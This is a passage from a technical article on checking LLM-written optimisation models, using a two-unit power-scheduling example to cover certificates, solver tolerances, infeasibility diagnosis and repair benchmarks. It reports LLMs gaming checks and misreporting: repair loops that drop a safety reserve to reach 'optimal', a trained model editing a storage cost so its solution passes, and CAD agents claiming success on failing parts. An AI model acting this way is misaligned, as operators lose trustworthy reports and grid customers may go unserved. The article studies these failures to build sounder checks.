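         ≥ 20·90 + 20·20 = 2,200
```

An engineer can check these six lines without trusting the solver. With the $2,200 schedule, they establish the whole optimal verdict.

### Exact solvers and proof logging

Most solvers do not produce such a proof for integer problems. Gurobi's *Tolerances and Ill Conditioning*, a page from an older manual, says that the company cannot provide a mathematical proof that a mixed-integer solution is optimal. One reason is that nearly all solvers use floating-point numbers, which keep about 16 significant digits and round off the rest.

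As an alternative, the open-source solver SCIP now has a mode that solves mixed-integer linear programs without tolerances or effects from rounding errors (Hojny, Besançon and colleagues, 2025, *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0*). It can also write a file in the VIPR format containing the problem in exact numbers, the solution, the claimed bounds and a list of derivation steps. These steps may use weighted sums, rounding and case splits, as in the proofs above. SCIP comes with a checker for these files, and a second checker has been formally verified, meaning that its developers proved the program correct.

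Before the search, a solver simplifies the problem in a stage called presolve, for example by removing redundant constraints. VIPR can't yet record this stage, so SCIP's main certificate proves the result only for the simplified problem. A separate certificate confirms that the final solution is feasible in the original problem, but a faulty simplification could still rule out a cheaper schedule.

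Exact solving is also slower. Hojny and colleagues compared SCIP's exact mode with its default settings on 350 test runs that at least one of the versions they tested finished within two hours. The default version finished 342 and the exact mode 161. They estimated that the exact mode was about ten times slower, though this varied widely between problems. That may be acceptable for a planning study, but not for a schedule the operator needs within minutes.

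VeriPB is another proof format, for problems in which every variable is 0 or 1. *Certified Branch-and-Bound MaxSAT Solving (Extended Version)* (2025) explains that once a solver has found a solution, it can add a constraint requiring a better objective value. If the proof then reaches the contradiction 0 ≥ 1, the solution was optimal. Constraint solvers can also log proofs. *Towards a Certifying Grounder* (2026) cites an auditable constraint solver by Gocht, McCreesh and Nordström from 2022 and a proof-logging framework by Flippo and colleagues from 2024. Unit commitment doesn't fit VeriPB directly, because its outputs in MW are not limited to 0 and 1.

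A proof about the solver's input doesn't rule out errors in how a program translated the problem into that input. *PBLean* (2026) rules out these errors for some problems. It checks VeriPB proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, and also proves there that the translation into 0/1 constraints is correct. The result is a theorem about the original mathematical problem, though someone still has to state that problem correctly in Lean.

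Certificates can also show that a correct formulation is still correct after an LLM rewrites it to run faster. *RPX* (Bai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a checker that takes the old formulation, the new one and a certificate. It accepts the pair only if every feasible solution of either formulation can be turned into a feasible solution of the other that is no worse. In the example, fixing u_B at 1 would pass, since lines 1 to 4 of the proof above justify it. Removing the reserve would fail, because it allows the $1,800 schedule and the original has no feasible schedule that cheap.

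Bai and colleagues tested the checker on an AI agent's rewrites of 240 standard benchmark problems. It certified all of them, with a median checking time of 0.312 seconds, excluding the time taken to produce the certificates. It also rejected all 12,544 certificates known to be invalid. The guarantee covers only how the rewrite relates to the original formulation, so if the original lacks a reserve constraint, a certified rewrite will lack it too.

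### Tolerances and large constants

Ordinary solvers allow for rounding errors by accepting small violations. By default, Gurobi lets a constraint be off by 0.000001 and a whole-number variable by 0.00001. IBM's *integrality tolerance* gives the same whole-number tolerance for CPLEX 12.9, and the *List of options* for HiGHS, an open-source solver, gives 0.000001 for mixed-integer problems. Defaults can change between versions, so an engineer should confirm them for the installed release. Gurobi's *What's New* lists greater solution precision among the advances in the current version, 14.0.

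These amounts are harmless until the formulation multiplies them by a large number. The correct limit for unit B is p_B ≤ 60·u_B. A draft could state the 60 MW maximum separately and use p_B ≤ 1,000,000·u_B, known as a big-M constraint, to keep B at zero when it is off. This works in exact arithmetic, since u_B = 0 forces p_B to 0. But the solver also accepts u_B = 0.00001 as "off", which allows an off unit to produce up to 1,000,000 × 0.00001 = 10 MW.

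To see the damage, set the reserve aside and let demand be 110 MW. These are the correct schedule and one that the solver could accept:

| | Unit A | Unit B | B's switch | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90 MW | 20 MW | 1 | $2,600 |
| Accepted within tolerance | 100 MW | 10 MW | 0.00001 | $2,400 |

The second schedule avoids B's 20 MW minimum because the minimum is also multiplied by the switch and shrinks to almost zero. This schedule looks $200 cheaper, but if the control system rounds the switch to 0 and leaves B off, supply falls 10 MW short.

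The best remedy is the smallest constant that is still correct. With 60 in place of 1,000,000, the same tolerance allows B only 0.0006 MW. Gurobi's *Tolerances and User-Scaling* also suggests an indicator constraint, which directly requires p_B = 0 when u_B = 0 but can take longer to solve. The IntegralityFocus setting, which is off by default, makes the solver try harder to avoid such solutions, but it does not always succeed.

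Tightening the tolerance is less dependable. Even at Gurobi's minimum of 0.000000001, a unit that is switched off could still produce 0.001 MW in the faulty draft, and solving may take much longer. *GUROBI MIP Integrality*, by the modelling-software maker AIMMS, warns that too small a value can make Gurobi report a feasible problem as infeasible.

Units matter too, because Gurobi's tolerances are fixed amounts, not percentages. An error of 0.000001 in the power balance is 1 watt if the model uses megawatts and 1 kilowatt if it uses gigawatts.

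Poor scaling can even change the status. Gurobi gives the example of a linear program with an optimal value of about −4,497. Multiplying or dividing its columns by random factors only changes the variables' units, so the optimal value should stay the same. With factors of up to 10 million, Gurobi still found the value but warned of a constraint violation of 839,220. With factors of up to 100 million, it returned "infeasible or unbounded". If a repair loop passed this status to an LLM, the LLM would look for a conflict that doesn't exist. Gurobi advises keeping the coefficients within six orders of magnitude of each other, which a validator can check before the solve.

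The loop should also distinguish between a solver's different "optimal" statuses, or it can miss a warning that variables meant to be integers are not whole. CPLEX has a separate status for an optimal solution that violates the whole-number tolerance. When called from AMPL, a modelling language, Gurobi returns code 0 for an optimal solution and code 2 for one whose "integer" variables are not whole.

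### Wrong answers from solvers

Solvers also contain programming errors. *Efficient and Reliable Hitting-Set Computations for the Implicit Hitting Set Approach* (2025) describes an algorithm that calls an integer solver repeatedly. Proof logging showed that Gurobi wrongly reported optimality nine times, on four problem instances, and that SCIP returned four wrong results in its exact mode, which removes rounding errors but can still have bugs.

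These errors look rare, since the fastest proof-logging version of the algorithm solved 741 instances in the same tests. Writing its proofs added a median of 10.7% to the running time. Checking them took a median of 5.9 times the solving time, and the checker finished 712 of them within its ten-hour limit.

A solver can wrongly report a solution as optimal even when the model is tiny. In a support-forum thread titled *Potential Numerical Bug in MIP Solving*, a user of Gurobi 12.0.2 posted a minimisation problem with two whole-number variables and six constraints. With default settings, Gurobi found the solution (−43, 19), with a value of 1,593.39. With three settings changed, it reported 1,616.04 as optimal, with a gap of zero. Substitution shows that (−43, 19) satisfies all six constraints, so 1,616.04 was not the minimum. Gurobi's staff blamed floating-point numbers and the unusual combination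 of settings. Yet one of the three changes was a tighter whole-number tolerance, and another was the setting Gurobi recommends for resolving an "infeasible or unbounded" status.

The same user posted a larger model in another thread, also titled *Potential Numerical Bug in MIP Solving*. Gurobi's "optimal" value was about 3,754 with default settings and 3,759 with five settings changed. A staff member reproduced the difference and wrote that it looked like a bug.

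Developers look for such faults with tools like *MIP-DD* (Hoen, Kamp and Gleixner, 2024), a delta debugger. It shrinks a model that triggers an error until only a small example remains.

### Recomputing every constraint in separate code

A short program can catch the off unit that produces 10 MW, and any other solution that breaks a constraint, whether the cause is a tolerance or a bug. It takes the switches and outputs from the solver, but reads the limits, demand and prices from the operator's own data:

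```
tol = 0.01                                        # MW
on  = {g: round(u[g]) for g in units}

for g in units:
    check(p[g] >= p_min[g]*on[g] - tol)
    check(p[g] <= p_max[g]*on[g] + tol)
check(abs(sum(p[g] for g in units) - demand) <= tol)
check(sum(p_max[g]*on[g] - p[g] for g in units) >= reserve - tol)

total = sum(cost[g]*p[g] for g in units)          # compare with solver
```

The second line rounds every switch to 0 or 1, because in the real plant each switch is either on or off. In the faulty 110 MW schedule, B's switch rounds to 0, so its output may be at most 0.01 MW. Its output is 10 MW, so the program rejects the schedule. The 0.01 MW tolerance is an engineering choice, large enough to ignore rounding noise and far too small to hide a real shortfall.

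After this kind of rejection, the system can fix the switches at their rounded values and solve again for only the outputs. With B off, the 110 MW problem is infeasible, which confirms that the schedule depended on the tolerance.

This program confirms that a schedule is feasible and recalculates its cost, but it doesn't test whether a cheaper schedule exists. In the two-variable forum case, the point with value 1,616.04 satisfies every constraint and would pass. To catch a false claim of optimality, a system can solve the problem again with another solver or other settings. If the two "optimal" values differ by more than the allowed gap, at least one verdict is wrong. Substituting the better solution into the constraints then shows whether it is feasible. Agreement between two solvers is weaker evidence than a certificate, but much easier to obtain.

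An infeasible verdict comes with no schedule for the checking program to check. For a linear program, a Farkas certificate can be checked instead. Otherwise, the operator may have a schedule known to work, such as one from an earlier day with the same data. If that schedule satisfies every constraint in the draft model, the infeasible verdict is false.

The separate checking code can also contain mistakes. FrontierOR ran each task's feasibility checker on all of Gurobi's reference solutions. When the checker and Gurobi disagreed, the fault could be in the checker, the Gurobi code, the data reading, the tolerances or the formulation, and FrontierOR repaired whichever was wrong. An LLM had written both the checker and the Gurobi code from the same extracted formulation, so a constraint missing from the formulation could be missing from both. Fifteen specialists therefore also compared the formulations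 and checkers with the original papers.

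## Diagnosing an infeasible model and repairing it

An infeasible status shows that the constraints conflict, but not which ones. In a model with hundreds of constraints, an LLM could only guess where to look, so many repair loops have the solver compute an irreducible infeasible subsystem (IIS). *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* (2026) defines an IIS as a set of constraints that cannot all be satisfied together, but can be if any one of them is removed. *Multi-Objective Infeasibility Diagnosis for Routing Problems Using Large Language Models* (2025) cites a 1991 paper by Chinneck and Dravnieks for the idea. Gurobi and CPLEX can compute an IIS.

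### How to find an IIS

The simplest way to find an irreducible infeasible subsystem (IIS) is to remove the constraints one at a time and solve the model again after each removal. If the model is still infeasible, the remaining constraints conflict without the removed one, so it stays out. If the model becomes feasible, the constraint goes back in. The constraints left after one pass form an IIS.

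Here is one pass over the two-unit example with the demand mistyped as 900 MW. The rule that each switch is 0 or 1 stays in place throughout.

| Constraint removed | Model without it | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Demand of 900 MW | feasible | put back |
| Maximum of unit A | infeasible | leave out |
| Minimum of unit A | infeasible | leave out |
| Maximum of unit B | infeasible | leave out |
| Minimum of unit B | infeasible | leave out |
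| Reserve of 30 MW | feasible | put back |

The IIS consists of the demand and reserve constraints. The units have 160 MW of capacity, and the 30 MW reserve leaves at most 130 MW to meet the demand of 900 MW.

The result depends on the order in which the program tests the constraints. If it works from the bottom of the table upwards, it removes the reserve first, and the model stays infeasible because 900 MW also exceeds the full 160 MW. That pass ends with the demand constraint and the two maximum limits, the same constraints that the Farkas certificate combined. Both sets are correct IISs, but one pass finds only one of them. Commercial solvers have faster methods for large models, but an LLM given one IIS from them may still miss other conflicts.

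### What an IIS leaves open

An IIS shows which constraints conflict, but not which of them is wrong. Three different situations in the two-unit example put the same two constraints in the IIS:

| Situation | Constraints in the IIS | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Demand is 90 MW, but the draft says 900 | demand, reserve | correct the number |
| Demand really is 150 MW | demand, reserve | report a shortage |
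| Demand is 90 MW, but a wrong entry holds unit B off | demand, reserve | remove the entry |

In the last situation, the draft contains the bound u_B = 0, perhaps left over from a maintenance day. Unit A alone can supply only 70 MW if it keeps 30 MW in reserve. A full IIS includes the bound, but a system that passes only constraint names to the LLM leaves out the one faulty item. *ORLoopBench* (Ao, Simchi-Levi and Wang, 2026), a collection of repair problems, deliberately includes such cases, where the listed constraint is a symptom of a faulty variable bound. A repair loop should therefore pass on the bounds and data values as well as the constraints.

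### Repairs that hide the problem

Suppose the LLM receives the IIS for the 900 MW draft and turns the balance equation into an upper limit, p_A + p_B ≤ 900. The plants no longer have to meet demand, but the change looks harmless because they shouldn't produce more than customers use. The solver now returns "optimal" at $800, with unit A off and unit B at 20 MW. Unit B runs only because the reserve has to come from a running unit. The schedule falls 880 MW short of the stated demand and 70 MW short of the real demand.

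The 150 MW case is harder because the draft contains no mistake, but the units can keep only 10 MW of the required 30 MW in reserve. The loop should report that the system is 20 MW short. A loop designed to continue until it gets a solution will try removing constraints, and removing the reserve requirement makes the model feasible. The solver then returns "optimal" at $4,000, with A at 100 MW and B at 50 MW. This schedule meets demand and respects every unit limit, but the units can't cover a rise in demand of more than 10 MW.

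Some systems explicitly prompt an LLM for this kind of repair. *Co-evolving Agent Architectures and Interpretable Reasoning for Automated Optimization* (2026) lists the steps of an agent that tells an LLM to "circumvent the identified strict infeasibility" and then to adjust the big-M constants. These instructions give the LLM no way to reply that the requirements contradict each other.

Solvers offer a more careful tool, which adds a slack variable to a constraint and penalises its use. For the reserve, let s be the shortfall in megawatts. The constraint becomes "spare capacity + s ≥ 30", and the objective gains a penalty for each unit of s. With demand at 150 MW, the solver returns s = 20, so the operator knows the reserve is 20 MW short.

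The same change is risky as a permanent repair. Suppose the penalty is $10 per missing megawatt and demand is back at 90 MW. Running unit A alone costs $1,800 and leaves the reserve 20 MW short, which brings the total to $2,000 with the penalty. The schedule with the full reserve costs $2,200, so the solver chooses the shortage even though the units could have supplied the full reserve. Any penalty above $20 per megawatt prevents this here, but the penalty needed differs from model to model. Solving twice is safer, first for the smallest possible shortage and then for the lowest cost at that shortage.

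The size of a change is also a poor guide to its harm. In the 150 MW case, the operator could close the same gap by giving up 20 MW of reserve or by disconnecting 20 MW of customers. *Multi-Objective Infeasibility Diagnosis for Routing Problems Using Large Language Models* notes that most existing methods aim for minimal adjustments and often overlook the user's preferences and the model's original objectives.

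An LLM can even learn from its training to prefer a harmful repair. In one *ORLoopBench* example, a transport model has 100 units of supply and 115 of demand. A trained model cuts one customer's demand from 35 to 20, and Ao and colleagues credit it with recognising that demand is easier to adjust than capacity. That rule works well in the benchmark because a program created this type of error by inflating the largest demand. On a grid, the same rule would cut the 150 MW of demand to 130 MW, and the solver would return "optimal" at $3,200 for a plan that leaves 20 MW of customer demand unserved.

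### Telling a modelling error from a problem with no solution

A loop can avoid these repairs by rejecting any edit that moves a constraint further from the operator's description and data. When the solver finds the model infeasible, the system compares every item in the IIS with the description and data. If an item differs, the draft has a modelling error, and the LLM corrects that item. If every item matches, the requirements themselves conflict, and the system reports this.

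If every constraint in one IIS is correct, the comparison can stop there, however large the model is. Any faithful model must contain the same conflict, so no correction elsewhere could make it feasible. In the 150 MW case, an engineer needs to confirm only the demand, the reserve, the two capacities and that each unit is either on or off.

The comparison misses the error if the source is wrong too. If the operator's own spreadsheet lists 900 MW, every item matches, and the system reports that it can serve 130 MW and is 770 MW short. This is still much better than an $800 schedule, because anyone who knows the plant will see that the shortfall is absurd.

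Existing systems mostly handle modelling mistakes and conflicting requirements in the same way. Xie's ORPilot treats every infeasible verdict as a mistake and asks the LLM to revise the model. Xie reports that one or two retries fix most failures. But if the requirements conflict, no faithful revision can make the model feasible, so the loop uses up its attempts and ends with a general failure message. Xie suggests classifying the infeasibility before any retry, then using the IIS to explain a real conflict in plain language, for example that weekly capacity is too low for the minimum demand in week 3.

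Yang and colleagues chose the opposite policy. Their loop repairs the code but not the formulation, and it stops if the code runs and the solver reports "infeasible" or "unbounded". Such a loop should not remove the reserve, but it also leaves the mistyped 900 MW in place.

### Constraints that a repair may never relax

For a system that people depend on, the operator should list the protected constraints before the loop starts. A reasonable list for power scheduling would include these:

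| Protected item | In the example | Effect of relaxing it |
|---|---|---|
| Physical balance | output equals demand | customers lose supply, or the plan is impossible |
| Equipment limits | unit A runs at 50 to 100 MW | the plan asks for output the unit can't give |
| Safety margins | 30 MW of reserve | a fault or a rise in demand causes a shortage |
| Legal and contractual duties | an emissions limit, if there is one | the operator breaks a rule without knowing |
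| Input data | demand of 150 MW | the solver answers a different question |

The LLM may still correct any of these, such as the 900 MW, if the draft misstates it. The operator may also decide to accept 10 MW of reserve for an hour, but a person with the authority to do so must make that decision. The loop can relax a preference on its own, such as avoiding starting unit B at night, if the operator has marked it as a preference.

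An instruction in the prompt isn't enough to enforce the list. A program should store the protected constraints and data, compare them with the model after every edit and reject any change that the source does not support. A common alternative is to limit edits to constraints in the IIS. *ORLoopBench*, for example, penalises edits outside the IIS during training to discourage indirect fixes. This would not protect the reserve in the 150 MW case, because the reserve is itself in the IIS.

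### OptiRepair: ten kinds of error in supply-chain models

*OptiRepair* (Ao, Simchi-Levi and Wang, 2026) measured how well LLMs repair infeasible models. Its 976 problems describe supply chains with two to five stages, from factory to retailer, over 12 to 24 periods. Each starts as a working linear program. Software then inserts one of ten kinds of error and confirms that a known correction restores the model. The average IIS has 12.3 constraints, so the fault is much less obvious than in the two-unit example.

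The LLM has 20 steps to make the model feasible, using a fixed set of actions: requesting an IIS, checking how much room a constraint has left, relaxing or removing a constraint, or changing a number. A second stage then checks whether the solution makes operational sense, such as whether stock levels are reasonably steady and costs match the problem data. If the solution fails, the LLM receives an explanation and has up to three rounds to correct it.

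The researchers tested 22 general-purpose models on 284 of the problems and used the other 692 to train two small models, one for each stage, with 8 billion parameters each. The training program searched for successful repair sequences, taught the model to imitate them, and then rewarded it based on the solver's result.

| | Feasible again | Feasible and passes the checks |
|---|---|---|
| 22 general models, average | 27.6% | 21.3% |
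| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.9% | 42.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 53.5% | 42.2% |
| Trained 8B models | 97.2% | 81.7% |

Even the general models' 27.6% average is too high, because 30 of the 284 problems contain a cost error that leaves the optimisation model feasible from the start. Without those problems, the average is at most about 21%.

Most of the gap comes from restoring feasibility. Replacing the trained model with GPT-5.2 in that stage lowered the final score from 81.7% to 55.6%, while replacing it in the second stage lowered the score only to 68.7%. Better prompts did not reliably make up for the lack of training. Hints about supply chains raised Claude Opus 4.5 from 30.3% to 37.7% but lowered GPT-5.2 from 42.2% to 18.1%.

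The results for each type of error show where an IIS helps. Each figure is the share of problems whose final model was feasible and passed the checks.

| Inserted error | GPT-5.2 | Trained 8B models |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted storage costs | 100% | 100% |
| Impossible stock balance | 73.3% | 96.7% |
| Minimum order above the supply limit | 57.1% | 96.4% |
| Wrong coefficient on deliveries | 50.0% | 91.7% |
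| Deliveries missing at one stage | 41.9% | 64.5% |
| Capacity far below demand | 38.7% | 61.3% |
| Reversed sign in the demand link | 36.0% | 88.0% |
| Overstated demand | 7.4% | 85.2% |
| Orders forced to grow at each stage | 7.1% | 89.3% |
| Wrong time period in the demand link | 6.7% | 86.7% |

GPT-5.2 did well when the IIS directly identified the faulty constraint, as with the impossible stock balance, but badly when the effects of the error spread to other stages. Overstated demand, the same kind of mistake as the 900 MW figure, was among the hardest errors for it.

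### What the OptiRepair scores leave out

The training and test problems use different supply chains but the same ten error types, inserted by the same program. In a printed transcript, the trained model's output includes the benchmark's own category label, "ME-4 error", before the model relaxes a capacity limit. The model's 97.2% score therefore measures how well it repairs familiar kinds of error, and its score on an unfamiliar kind could be much lower.

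Every test problem also has a known correction, so "no solution exists" is never the right answer. In training, the model gained 100 points for an "optimal" status and lost 50 otherwise. In the 150 MW case, a model would score higher by removing the reserve than by reporting the shortage, unless another check intervened.

The checks of operating sense are weaker than they first appear. Ao and colleagues define five, but they chose which ones to apply to each error type because correct repairs of some errors would fail some of the checks. They applied at most three to any problem, and only one for four of the ten error types. An engineer with a broken model doesn't know the error type, so couldn't choose the checks this way.

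An LLM can also satisfy a check by changing the data. In another part of the same transcript, the second stage flags the solution because the retailer holds more stock than the warehouse, although storage costs $8 at the retailer and $3 at the warehouse. The LLM changes the retailer's cost to $3, and the solution passes. The inserted error was in the capacity, so the $8 was almost certainly correct. Checking the costs against the original data would have caught the edit.

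The paper reports that roughly one in four feasible repairs broke an operating rule. That figure includes three of the 22 models that scored close to zero mainly because their replies had the wrong format, which has nothing to do with supply chains. Among the other 19, 86.7% of feasible repairs passed the checks, so the failure rate was closer to one in eight. Newer models have since replaced the 22 general models, so these scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

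Before inserting the errors, the program tightened each model with extra limits on supply and late orders, because a looser model could have stayed feasible despite the error. In an ordinary model without those limits, the same mistakes might produce an "optimal" status, and a repair loop that starts only when the solver reports infeasibility would never run.

### ORLoopBench: newer models and smaller problems

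*ORLoopBench* covers more kinds of models, including mixed-integer ones, and has results for LLMs from early 2026. A repair counts as successful if the model is feasible and its objective value is within 5% of the original. Every action, including requesting the IIS, uses a step.

| | Linear, 5 steps | Linear, 10 steps | Mixed-integer, 5 steps | Mixed-integer, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained 8B models | 95.3% | 97.1% | 87.1% | 92.1% |
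| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.4% | 96.7% | 71.0% | 86.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.7% | 96.2% | 70.1% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.4% | 86.4% | 64.7% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.9% | 90.7% | 66.8% | 75.5% |

These scores are far higher than those in *OptiRepair*, but the problems are much smaller, with an average of about ten constraints, 4.3 of them in the IIS. Claude Sonnet 4, which was tested on both sets, repaired 86.2% of the small linear problems within five steps but made only 26.4% of the supply-chain models feasible within 20. The size and structure of a model therefore matter at least as much as the age of the LLM, and a good score on small problems is weak evidence that an LLM can repair a full unit-commitment model.

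A successful repair doesn't prove that the LLM diagnosed the conflict correctly. Gemini 2.5 Flash repaired 70.7% of the linear problems within five steps but identified only 19.2% of the constraints that conflicted. In early tests, LLMs also scored 15% higher when constraints had names such as `c_key_capacity`, because the benchmark had used words like "key" to name the important ones. Ao and colleagues replaced the names with random codes for three of the nine error types.

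The way an LLM makes its repair matters a great deal. In the main test, it edits one constraint at a time. In a separate test on mixed-integer problems, it rewrote the whole model, and far fewer of the results were right:

| | Rewritten model solves | Objective value is also correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 90% | 28.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85% | 22.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82% | 17.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3% | 0.8% |

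When an LLM rewrites a whole model, it can change correct costs, variables and links between constraints. About two-thirds of GPT-5.4's rewrites that could be solved had the wrong objective value. The benchmark could detect this because it had the original models. An operator whose first draft is infeasible has no correct value to compare with, which is a strong reason to allow the LLM only small, recorded edits.

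### Can an LLM recognise that no solution exists?

An LLM could also learn to predict infeasibility directly. *Infeasibility Aware Large Language Models for Combinatorial Optimization* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests this on problems, about half of which have a solution. One task is to decide whether three colours are enough to colour the points of a network so that no two linked points share a colour.

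| | Solvable problems recognised | Unsolvable problems recognised |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9% | 99.8% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.3% | 100% |
| Trained Llama 3.1 8B, eight attempts | 95.8% | 81.9% |

GPT-5.2 labelled almost every network impossible. It would have scored nearly perfectly on a test with only unsolvable problems, just as a model that never labels a problem unsolvable can score well on *OptiRepair*. A fair test of a repair loop therefore needs both solvable and unsolvable problems.

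The trained model was more balanced, but its "infeasible" verdict is not a proof. If none of its eight attempts contains a valid solution, the system takes a majority vote on whether one exists. On a second task, fitting a problem onto the layout of a quantum computer, the model recognised 99.8% of the unsolvable cases, but only 75.6% when the problems were unlike its training data.

A prediction of this kind can be useful where a proof takes too long. On the quantum-computer task, Gurobi proved only 17.2% of the unsolvable cases infeasible within 60 seconds, using an LLM-written model. But once the solver has proved a power schedule infeasible, it is still unclear whether the model matches the operator's requirements. A prediction could help decide which drafts an engineer looks at first, but the loop shouldn't relax a constraint or report a shortage on the basis of one.

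### When to stop and what to undo

Extra attempts help some models more than others. On the mixed-integer problems in *ORLoopBench*, going from five steps to ten raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score by almost 16 percentage points. On the linear problems, the extra steps didn't help Gemini 3.1 Pro. *A²utoLPBench* (2026) describes a loop that ends when an LLM critic agrees with the answer or the attempts run out. The loop gave a useful gain on benchmarks that were hard for the models and almost none on those where they already scored near the maximum. A team should therefore set the limit on attempts from tests on its own kind of model.

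Long repair attempts often fail because fixing one conflict exposes or creates another. This happened in 42 of the 100 failures that Ao and colleagues examined from their trained model on *ORLoopBench*. In 22 others the model changed the wrong constraint, and in 18 it relaxed the right one by too little. The rest were conflicts too large to resolve in time or repairs that spoiled the objective. In one case, GPT-4.1 mini diagnosed two constraints correctly, then made a bad fix and spent the rest of its 20 steps on the new conflicts.

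The 900 MW draft shows why a loop needs to undo failed edits (rollback). Suppose the LLM first removes the reserve. The model is still infeasible, because demand exceeds the total capacity. The LLM then finds the typing error and corrects the demand to 90 MW. The solver now returns the $1,800 schedule from the first section, because the reserve is still missing. If the system had restored the reserve before the second edit, the solver would have returned the correct $2,200 schedule.

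The solver's status alone isn't enough to decide which edits to undo. If a draft has two errors, correcting one may leave the model infeasible, but that correction should stay. The system should keep an edit if it brings the model closer to the source and undo it otherwise, whatever the solver returns. *ORLoopBench* offers a simpler form of rollback, an action that resets the model to its starting state. *Fix What's Wrong, Keep What's Right* restricts local repairs to specified parts of the model and keeps the old version unless the new one passes its checks.

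For a safety-relevant model, the loop could follow these rules:

| Finding | Next step |
|---|---|
| An item in the IIS differs from the source | correct that item and solve again |
| Every item in the IIS matches the source | stop and report the conflict, with the size of the shortage |
| An edit has no support in the source | undo it |
| The LLM proposes an edit that the system has already undone | stop and ask an engineer |
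| The attempts run out | stop and hand over the first draft, its IIS and the list of edits |
| The model is feasible and the protected constraints are intact | stop repairing and check the schedule |

These rules don't apply to silent failures, which never trigger a repair. On the three public benchmarks that Xie used, most of ORPilot's failures were silent. Xie also tried having an LLM review the solutions. In early experiments this did more harm than good, because the reviewer can reject a correct solution and send it back for a repair that makes it wrong.

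## Testing a model that solves for missing or wrong parts

A silent failure produces no error message, and the operator usually has no correct optimal value to compare the result with. Several systems therefore test how the draft behaves, either by changing the problem in a way that should have a predictable effect or by picking out a small part that an LLM or a short program can check against the description.

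### How often a solvable draft is wrong

*ReLoop* (Lian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured silent failures on RetailOpt-190, a set of 190 retail stock-planning problems. The first section's figures for DeepSeek-V3.2, 91.1% solvable and 0.5% correct, come from this set. The basic problem covers three perishable products, five distribution centres and 20 periods. Lian and colleagues made 38 versions of it, for example with less storage or a minimum order size, and gave each version five sets of numbers. They count a draft as correct if its optimal value is within 0.01% of the reference value (1% for one family of problems with discrete orders).

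Claude Opus 4.6 did better than DeepSeek-V3.2. The solver could solve 72.1% of its drafts, but only 22.6% were correct, so almost half of all its drafts were silent failures.

Other engineering software has the same problem. *Done Is Not Correct* (2026) tested LLM agents on computer-aided design. In 22 of 156 single attempts, the agent claimed success and delivered a valid solid that failed at least one check of the requirements. When the agent had to measure its part before claiming success, this happened 5 times. It also claimed success less often, in 80.8% of attempts instead of 98%, but 96.0% of its claims were right, up from 64.1%.

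An agent can't measure a missing constraint directly, as it can the diameter of a hole, so it has to change something and check how the draft model responds.

### Changing a number and watching the cost

In a perturbation test, a program changes one number drastically and solves the draft model again. If the number matters, the objective should change or the draft should become infeasible. If neither happens, the draft probably doesn't use the number.

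Here is the test on four drafts of the two-unit example, with the reserve requirement multiplied by 100.

| Draft | Cost before | Result with 100 times the reserve | Test result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 30 MW | $2,200 | infeasible | pass |
| No reserve constraint | $1,800 | $1,800 | fail |
| Reserve coded as 3 MW | $1,800 | infeasible | pass |
| Reserve counts units that are off | $1,800 | infeasible | pass |

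In the test, the correct draft requires 3,000 MW of spare capacity, but the units have at most 70 MW left after meeting demand, so it has no feasible solution. The test catches the draft with no reserve constraint because its result doesn't change.

The third draft contains a typing error that sets the reserve requirement to 3 MW. Unit A alone has 10 MW to spare, which satisfies that requirement, so the solver returns the same unsafe $1,800 schedule. Multiplying the requirement by 100 gives 300 MW, which is also impossible to meet. The test therefore shows that the draft has a reserve constraint, but not whether the number in it is right.

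A smaller factor would catch this draft. Multiplying the reserve by 2.4 raises the correct requirement to 72 MW, just above the 70 MW limit, so the correct draft becomes infeasible. The faulty requirement rises to only 7.2 MW, so the faulty draft stays at $1,800 and fails the test. However, choosing 2.4 means first working out the 70 MW limit from the operator's own figures, which isn't necessary with a factor of 100.

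The fourth draft leaves the switches out of the reserve constraint, so it counts 60 MW of spare capacity on unit B while B is off. The draft passes with either factor because its total spare capacity is also 70 MW. The validator from the first section would still reject the $1,800 schedule that all three faulty drafts produce.

### How ReLoop runs the test

ReLoop, from February 2026, builds perturbation tests into a full drafting and repair system:

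1. The LLM writes the draft from a structured prompt. The prompt makes it restate the problem, write out the mathematics, choose a type for each variable, write the code and compare the code with the description.
2. The solver runs the draft. If the draft crashes, is infeasible or is unbounded, the LLM rewrites it up to three times, with the error message or the IIS as a guide.
3. The LLM lists up to ten constraints and ten cost or revenue terms that the description requires, and names the number that controls each one. A program changes each number in turn and solves again.
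4. If a part seems to be missing, the LLM tries to repair the draft, for up to three rounds.

The program multiplies capacities and costs by 0.001, demands and revenues by 100, and everything else by 0.01. If the objective changes by less than 5%, ReLoop starts a repair. It records a change of 5 to 30% without starting a repair, and treats a larger change as proof that the part is present. When the test concerns a constraint, an infeasible result also counts as proof.

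The same LLM writes the draft and the list of things to test. If it overlooks the reserve both times, no test checks for it. Lian and colleagues acknowledge this link between the draft and the tests.

ReLoop also has rules to prevent harmful repairs. A program rejects any repair that changes the problem data. This rule would have blocked the altered storage cost in the *OptiRepair* transcript. If a repair changes the objective value by more than 4%, ReLoop restores the previous draft and stops repairing.

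The 4% rule rejects repairs that change the cost too much, which is a poor reason when the draft itself may be wrong. In the two-unit example, correctly adding the missing reserve raises the cost by 22%, from $1,800 to $2,200. Under the published algorithm, ReLoop would detect the missing constraint, repair it and then undo the repair. It would return the $1,800 draft with its warning, so the operator would have to read the warnings as well as the schedule.

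### Why the test helped on one benchmark and not on another

Lian and colleagues added the parts of ReLoop one at a time. Each cell gives the share of drafts that the solver could solve, then the share that were correct. MAMO-ComplexLP is a public set of harder textbook-style problems, and they used 203 of them.

| | RetailOpt-190, Claude Opus 4.6 | RetailOpt-190, DeepSeek-V3.2 | MAMO-ComplexLP, Claude Opus 4.6 | MAMO-ComplexLP, DeepSeek-V3.2 |
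|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 72.1% / 22.6% | 91.1% / 0.5% | 94.1% / 70.4% | 93.6% / 60.1% |
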